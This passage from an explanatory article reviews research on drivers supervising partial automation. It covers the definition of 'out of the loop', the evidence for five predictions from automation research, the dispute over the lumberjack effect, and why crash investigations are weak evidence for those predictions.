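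### What "out of the loop" means in a car

To test the models, researchers need a way to identify an out-of-the-loop driver that doesn't depend on whether the driver crashed. For years, some researchers used the term for a driver who had handed over the steering, while others used it for one who had stopped paying attention.

A working group of researchers from universities, carmakers and NHTSA tried to settle the matter. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, define the driver's state by who physically controls the car and whether the driver is monitoring the situation:

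| | Driver is monitoring | Driver is not monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Driver controls the car | In the loop | Out of the loop |
| System controls the car | On the loop | Out of the loop |

They regard these as points on a continuum. A Level 2 driver who supervises properly is on the loop. Drivers can also be out of the loop without automation, for example when they read a message while steering by hand.

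Monitoring, in their sense, requires the driver both to look and to understand how the situation will develop, including what the automated system will do. By that standard, the test-track drivers who watched an obstacle and expected the car to brake were out of the loop, although a gaze camera would have classed them as attentive.

The definition of "out of the loop" is hard to apply. Merat and colleagues suggest measuring a driver's physical control with vehicle sensors, and their monitoring of the driving situation with cameras, physiological measurements and questionnaires. But a camera can't detect a mistaken expectation, and a driver who fills in a questionnaire after a crash may rationalise what happened.

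The working group also writes that researchers can assume drivers are out of the loop if they respond to an impending collision later or less efficiently than manual drivers. That assumption can't be used to test whether being out of the loop causes poor responses, because it makes the claim true by definition. The group does, though, call for a separate check on monitoring. A fair test would measure monitoring before the hazard appears and the driver's response afterwards.

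### Scoring the five predictions

The table rates the accuracy of the five predictions from the older research. None of the models predicted how large any effect would be in cars, so the last column gives what researchers have measured since.

| Prediction | Direction | Mechanism | Conditions | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers watch the road less as the system becomes more reliable | Partly supported | Doubtful | Mixed evidence | Not measured against reliability |
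| Drivers taking over respond later or less well than manual drivers | Supported in a simulator | Unclear | Partly known | Measured in simulators only |
| More automation improves routine performance and worsens recovery from failure | Untested in cars | Disputed | Disputed | Rankings only, from other fields |
| Drivers handle rare failures worst | Barely tested | Untested | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hands on the wheel or eyes on the road do not guarantee readiness | Well supported | Plausible | Poorly known | One set of track experiments |

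Most of the road studies found that drivers looked away for longer, or used their hands for other tasks more, when the car was steering. But these studies compared driving with automation on and off, so they didn't test the prediction, which is about how reliable the automation is. No field study described here compared a dependable system with an erratic one while keeping everything else the same. The Volvo trial came closest. Drivers were more distracted after an update that made lane centering drop out less often, but the researchers had also changed the recruitment and training. The Tesla owners in the MIT study kept supervising a system that often needed correcting, as the theory would predict.

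The models' proposed mechanism, complacency, has predicted drivers' behavior less well. If drivers become complacent as they see a system work reliably, their attention should decline over days or weeks, but Morando and colleagues found that it shifted as soon as drivers switched Autopilot on. This finding doesn't refute the theory, because experienced owners may have become complacent long before. But an immediate shift fits at least as well with drivers deciding to use their spare attention for something else.

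The evidence also conflicts on when people miss failures. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people missed them only when they had other tasks. The Mountain View and San Antonio drivers probably did have something else to attend to. But five of Victor's test-track drivers hit an obstacle after looking at the road throughout the preceding five seconds.

The best comparison for takeovers is still the one by Gold and colleagues, in which drivers taking over from automation braked or cornered more than twice as hard as manual drivers facing the same crash scene. The direction of this result fits the models' prediction, but the study couldn't separate the effect of automation from that of distraction because it had no manual group doing the same screen task. Experiments like this also usually measure responses from a takeover request, so they provide less evidence about failures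 that come without a warning.

The prediction that more automation makes failures worse remains untested in cars. A test would have to compare how drivers of simpler and more automated cars recover from the same failure. The Volvo trial compared cruise control alone with full Level 2 assistance, but it measured distraction, not recovery.

There is just as little evidence on rare failures. The simple version of the prediction is that drivers respond worse when failures are rare. Of the fatal crashes described here, only Mountain View has a documented history of the same fault, and it doesn't fit. The driver had corrected Autosteer at the same place twice in the previous month, but failed to correct it before the crash. In one of Victor's experiments, drivers also hit the obstacle after experiencing an earlier failure. Neither case settles the question, because neither had a comparison group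 of similar drivers facing their first failure. Manufacturers could test the prediction by checking their logs for whether drivers respond more slowly the further they have driven since they last had to correct the car.

The best-supported prediction is that having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road does not guarantee that a driver will avoid a crash. In all eleven emergency-scene crashes for which NHTSA had detailed data, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel beforehand. But this is also the easiest prediction to get right, since one counterexample is enough to confirm it. A more useful claim is that drivers who are watching the road still fail to avoid crashes often enough to matter. The evidence for that comes mainly from Victor's test-track study. The Philadelphia crash adds little, because the driver whom the camera classed as attentive was drunk and may have been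 looking at her phone.

NHTSA's review of Autopilot gives a rough idea of how much of the crash record these models cover. Of the crashes the agency kept in its analysis, 45 percent were frontal collisions, the type one would expect from drivers who had stopped supervising. Another 24 percent followed an accidental override of the steering, which fits the aviation research on mode confusion that the five predictions leave out. The other 31 percent involved a loss of grip, which the models barely address. The categories describe what the car did without recording what the driver was thinking, so they can't show that the models explain any particular crash.

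### The dispute over degree of automation

The prediction that more automation makes failures worse rests largely on the 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning, who work on nuclear control rooms, challenge it in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments included anyone other than students. Only one of those four, with air traffic controllers, had a result for how well people did their main task after a failure, and the rank correlation between that performance and the degree of automation was zero. They accept that the findings may be useful for simple work, but see little evidence that they apply to complex work.

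Jamieson and Skraaning also ran an experiment of their own, though they had not originally planned it as a test of the lumberjack effect. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), licensed operating crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant, with varying degrees of help from a computer system. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

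Four of the best-known defenders of the effect replied. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, make five objections:

- The failure was in the plant, where a relief valve failed to close. The procedure system, whose degree of automation varied, kept working. Better support might well help a crew deal with a broken valve.
- The measure of situation awareness asked operators which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
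- The operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did follow the predicted pattern, but the researchers gave them little weight.
- With only eight crews, the experiment could have missed a real effect.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test for a trade-off between routine performance and recovery.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and stood by their conclusion. When they added data from two more scenarios, they still found no effect on response time or task performance. That weakens the objection about sample size, but not the one about what failed.

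The effect on awareness is also unsettled in the nuclear field. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based procedures and found that, at the high level of automation, operators performed well and had a lower mental workload but less situation awareness.

Wickens and colleagues conclude that it is an open question whether the lumberjack effect holds in complex real settings. Their objection about the valve matters most for cars. A driver whose assistance keeps working when a tyre bursts is in a similar position to the plant crews. In most of the frontal Autopilot crashes, the assistance itself failed to deal with the hazard, and the plant experiment didn't test that kind of failure.

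The objection about students is weaker for cars than for power plants, because most drivers have had no training in supervising automation and so are more like the students than like licensed operators. But the students typically had a few hours of training at most and often experienced several failures per session, whereas drivers may have had months of practice and hardly any failures. The laboratory results therefore make it reasonable to expect the effect in cars, but they are a poor basis for estimating its size.

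It is also hard to say what a higher degree of automation means in a car. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation report on airlines that sorted cockpit automation into strict levels but later abandoned the levels, because pilots combine the functions in ways that don't form a single scale. Similarly, a Mach-E driver could use BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off, and it isn't obvious whether that is more or less automation than emergency braking alone. Even in the laboratory, performance doesn't always change steadily from one level of automation to the next. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people and computers did significantly worse when they generated options together than when either did so alone.

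Supporters of the lumberjack effect have added conditions to it. Slides hosted by NASA state that transparency, or making clear what the system is doing, can reduce the problems after a failure by supporting situation awareness. This is plausible and gives designers something to work on. It also makes the model harder to refute, because a defender can attribute any null result to a good display unless someone has defined "good" beforehand.

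### Why less attentive drivers can crash less

Even a perfect forecast of how badly drivers supervise would not be a forecast of crashes. A simple model shows why:

crashes per mile = hazards per mile × share the system misses × share of those the driver also misses

In manual driving, only the driver can respond to hazards, so the crash rate is the number of hazards multiplied by the share the driver misses. The figures below are invented for illustration and assume 100 hazards per million miles that would end in a crash if nobody braked or steered.

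| Who is driving | System misses | Driver misses | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driver | – | 1% | 1.0 |
| System, with a driver as alert as in manual driving | 5% | 1% | 0.05 |
| System, with a less attentive driver | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |
| System, with a very inattentive driver | 5% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Better system, with the same very inattentive driver | 1% | 30% | 0.3 |

In the third row, the driver is ten times as likely to miss a hazard as a manual driver, yet there are half as many crashes. The manufacturer could truthfully claim to have halved the crash rate, even though nine in ten of the remaining crashes would not have happened if drivers had stayed as alert as they are in manual driving.

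The out-of-the-loop models predict that the last factor in the formula, the share of hazards the driver misses, rises as the system's share falls. Whether the crash rate goes up or down depends on which share changes faster. The driver's share cannot exceed 100 percent, so in this example a system that misses fewer than 1 percent of hazards has a lower crash rate than the manual driver, even if the person in the car never intervenes.

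Real systems create hazards of their own, as when Autosteer turned into the gore area at Mountain View or FSD reportedly drove through a red light. If the system in the third row also made ten dangerous errors per million miles and the driver missed one in ten, that would add one crash per million miles and bring the total to 1.5, which is worse than manual driving.

The hazards that a system misses are not a random sample of road hazards. Fog may hide a stopped car from both the cameras and the driver, while an attentive driver can easily see a fire truck in daylight. To isolate the effect of automation on the driver, researchers would have to compare people supervising the system with people driving manually when both face hazards that the system misses.

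### Objections to reading the crashes as confirmation

Crash investigations cover only the cases in which the driver failed to prevent a crash. Over a billion miles, the system would miss 5,000 hazards with either group of drivers. The alert drivers in the second row of the table would catch 4,950 of them and have 50 crashes, while the less attentive drivers in the third row would catch 4,500 and have 500 crashes. An investigator who read ten crash files from each group might see no difference, because every file would describe a driver who did not respond adequately.

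Cases where drivers intervene in time are much harder to count than crashes. The MIT study counted thousands of them, but its sampling favoured drivers who had noticed something. The experiments by Gold and Victor avoid both kinds of selection because they include everyone who met the hazard, whether or not they crashed. They are therefore better evidence than the crash investigations that automation makes drivers respond worse, even though they took place in a simulator and on a test track. The investigations are more useful for showing that such failures happen on public roads and how a particular design allowed them.

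A second problem is circular reasoning. Investigators often infer from a driver's failure to respond that the driver relied too much on the system, then use that overreliance to explain the failure. The reasoning is sound only if there is separate evidence of what the driver was doing before the hazard appeared.

The evidence that the driver was distracted is good for Mountain View and San Antonio, weaker for Williston and almost absent for Delray Beach. Even good evidence of distraction doesn't establish overreliance on the automation, because people also get distracted in cars without it.

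The most damaging objection is that drivers also hit stopped vehicles and barriers without automation. Other cars had struck the barrier at Mountain View at least five times in the three years before the Tesla did. If manual drivers run into emergency scenes just as often per mile on the same roads, the Autopilot crashes need no special explanation. NHTSA did not publish a matching rate for manual driving, so its investigation can't rule this out.

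Controlled road trials have found differences in attention between automated and manual driving. In Gold's study, people driving manually responded better than those taking over from automation. Together, these findings make it likely that automation contributes to some of the crashes, but they don't show how many would have happened anyway.

Three of the crashes shouldn't count as successes for the out-of-the-loop models, because they have causes that the models don't address. The Philadelphia driver was drunk, and the driver at Katy had pressed the accelerator to the floor. The Fairfield driver said he was asleep, and nobody has confirmed that FSD was on. An automated car might tempt an impaired or tired person to drive, or keep them on the road when they would otherwise have drifted off it, but none of the investigations has established that either happened.

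The models also don't explain crashes that an attentive driver had no time to prevent. Some of the incidents in NHTSA's traffic-law inquiry may be of this kind, and counting them as failures of supervision would blame inattention when the driver had too little time to react.

### Has any model forecast a crash rate?

None of the models described here forecast a crash rate for partially automated cars before the crashes happened. The 2014 meta-analysis could not have done so, because its rank correlations cannot be converted into the share of hazards a driver will miss.

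Price was already complaining about the lack of data in 1985. In a passage that Jamieson and Skraaning quote, he wrote that methods for dividing work between people and machines would need large quantities of data on human performance, and that such data "do not now exist, and they probably never will". Cars may now provide some of that data, since they record far more about their operators than the plants and cockpits of 1985 did, though manufacturers hold most of those records.

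Models of braking come closest to a numerical forecast. Wang and Zhou fitted theirs to some drivers and tested it on others. When given the actual movement of the vehicle ahead, the model predicted the gap to that vehicle over the next five seconds with a typical error of 1.34 metres. The error rose to 1.84 metres when the model also had to predict the movement of the vehicle ahead. But the model covers only drivers who have already taken over, and the fatal crashes depended mostly on whether the driver would take over at all.

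Before releasing a system, a manufacturer could try to predict how often it will crash into stopped vehicles. The company would use test drives to estimate how often the system fails to respond to a stopped vehicle. It would then use trials with ordinary owners, after weeks of use, to estimate how often they also fail to respond when the system misses one and gives no warning. Multiplying these two rates by the number of stopped vehicles encountered per million miles would give a predicted crash rate. If the company published the prediction before release, outsiders could later compare it with the crashes that occurred.
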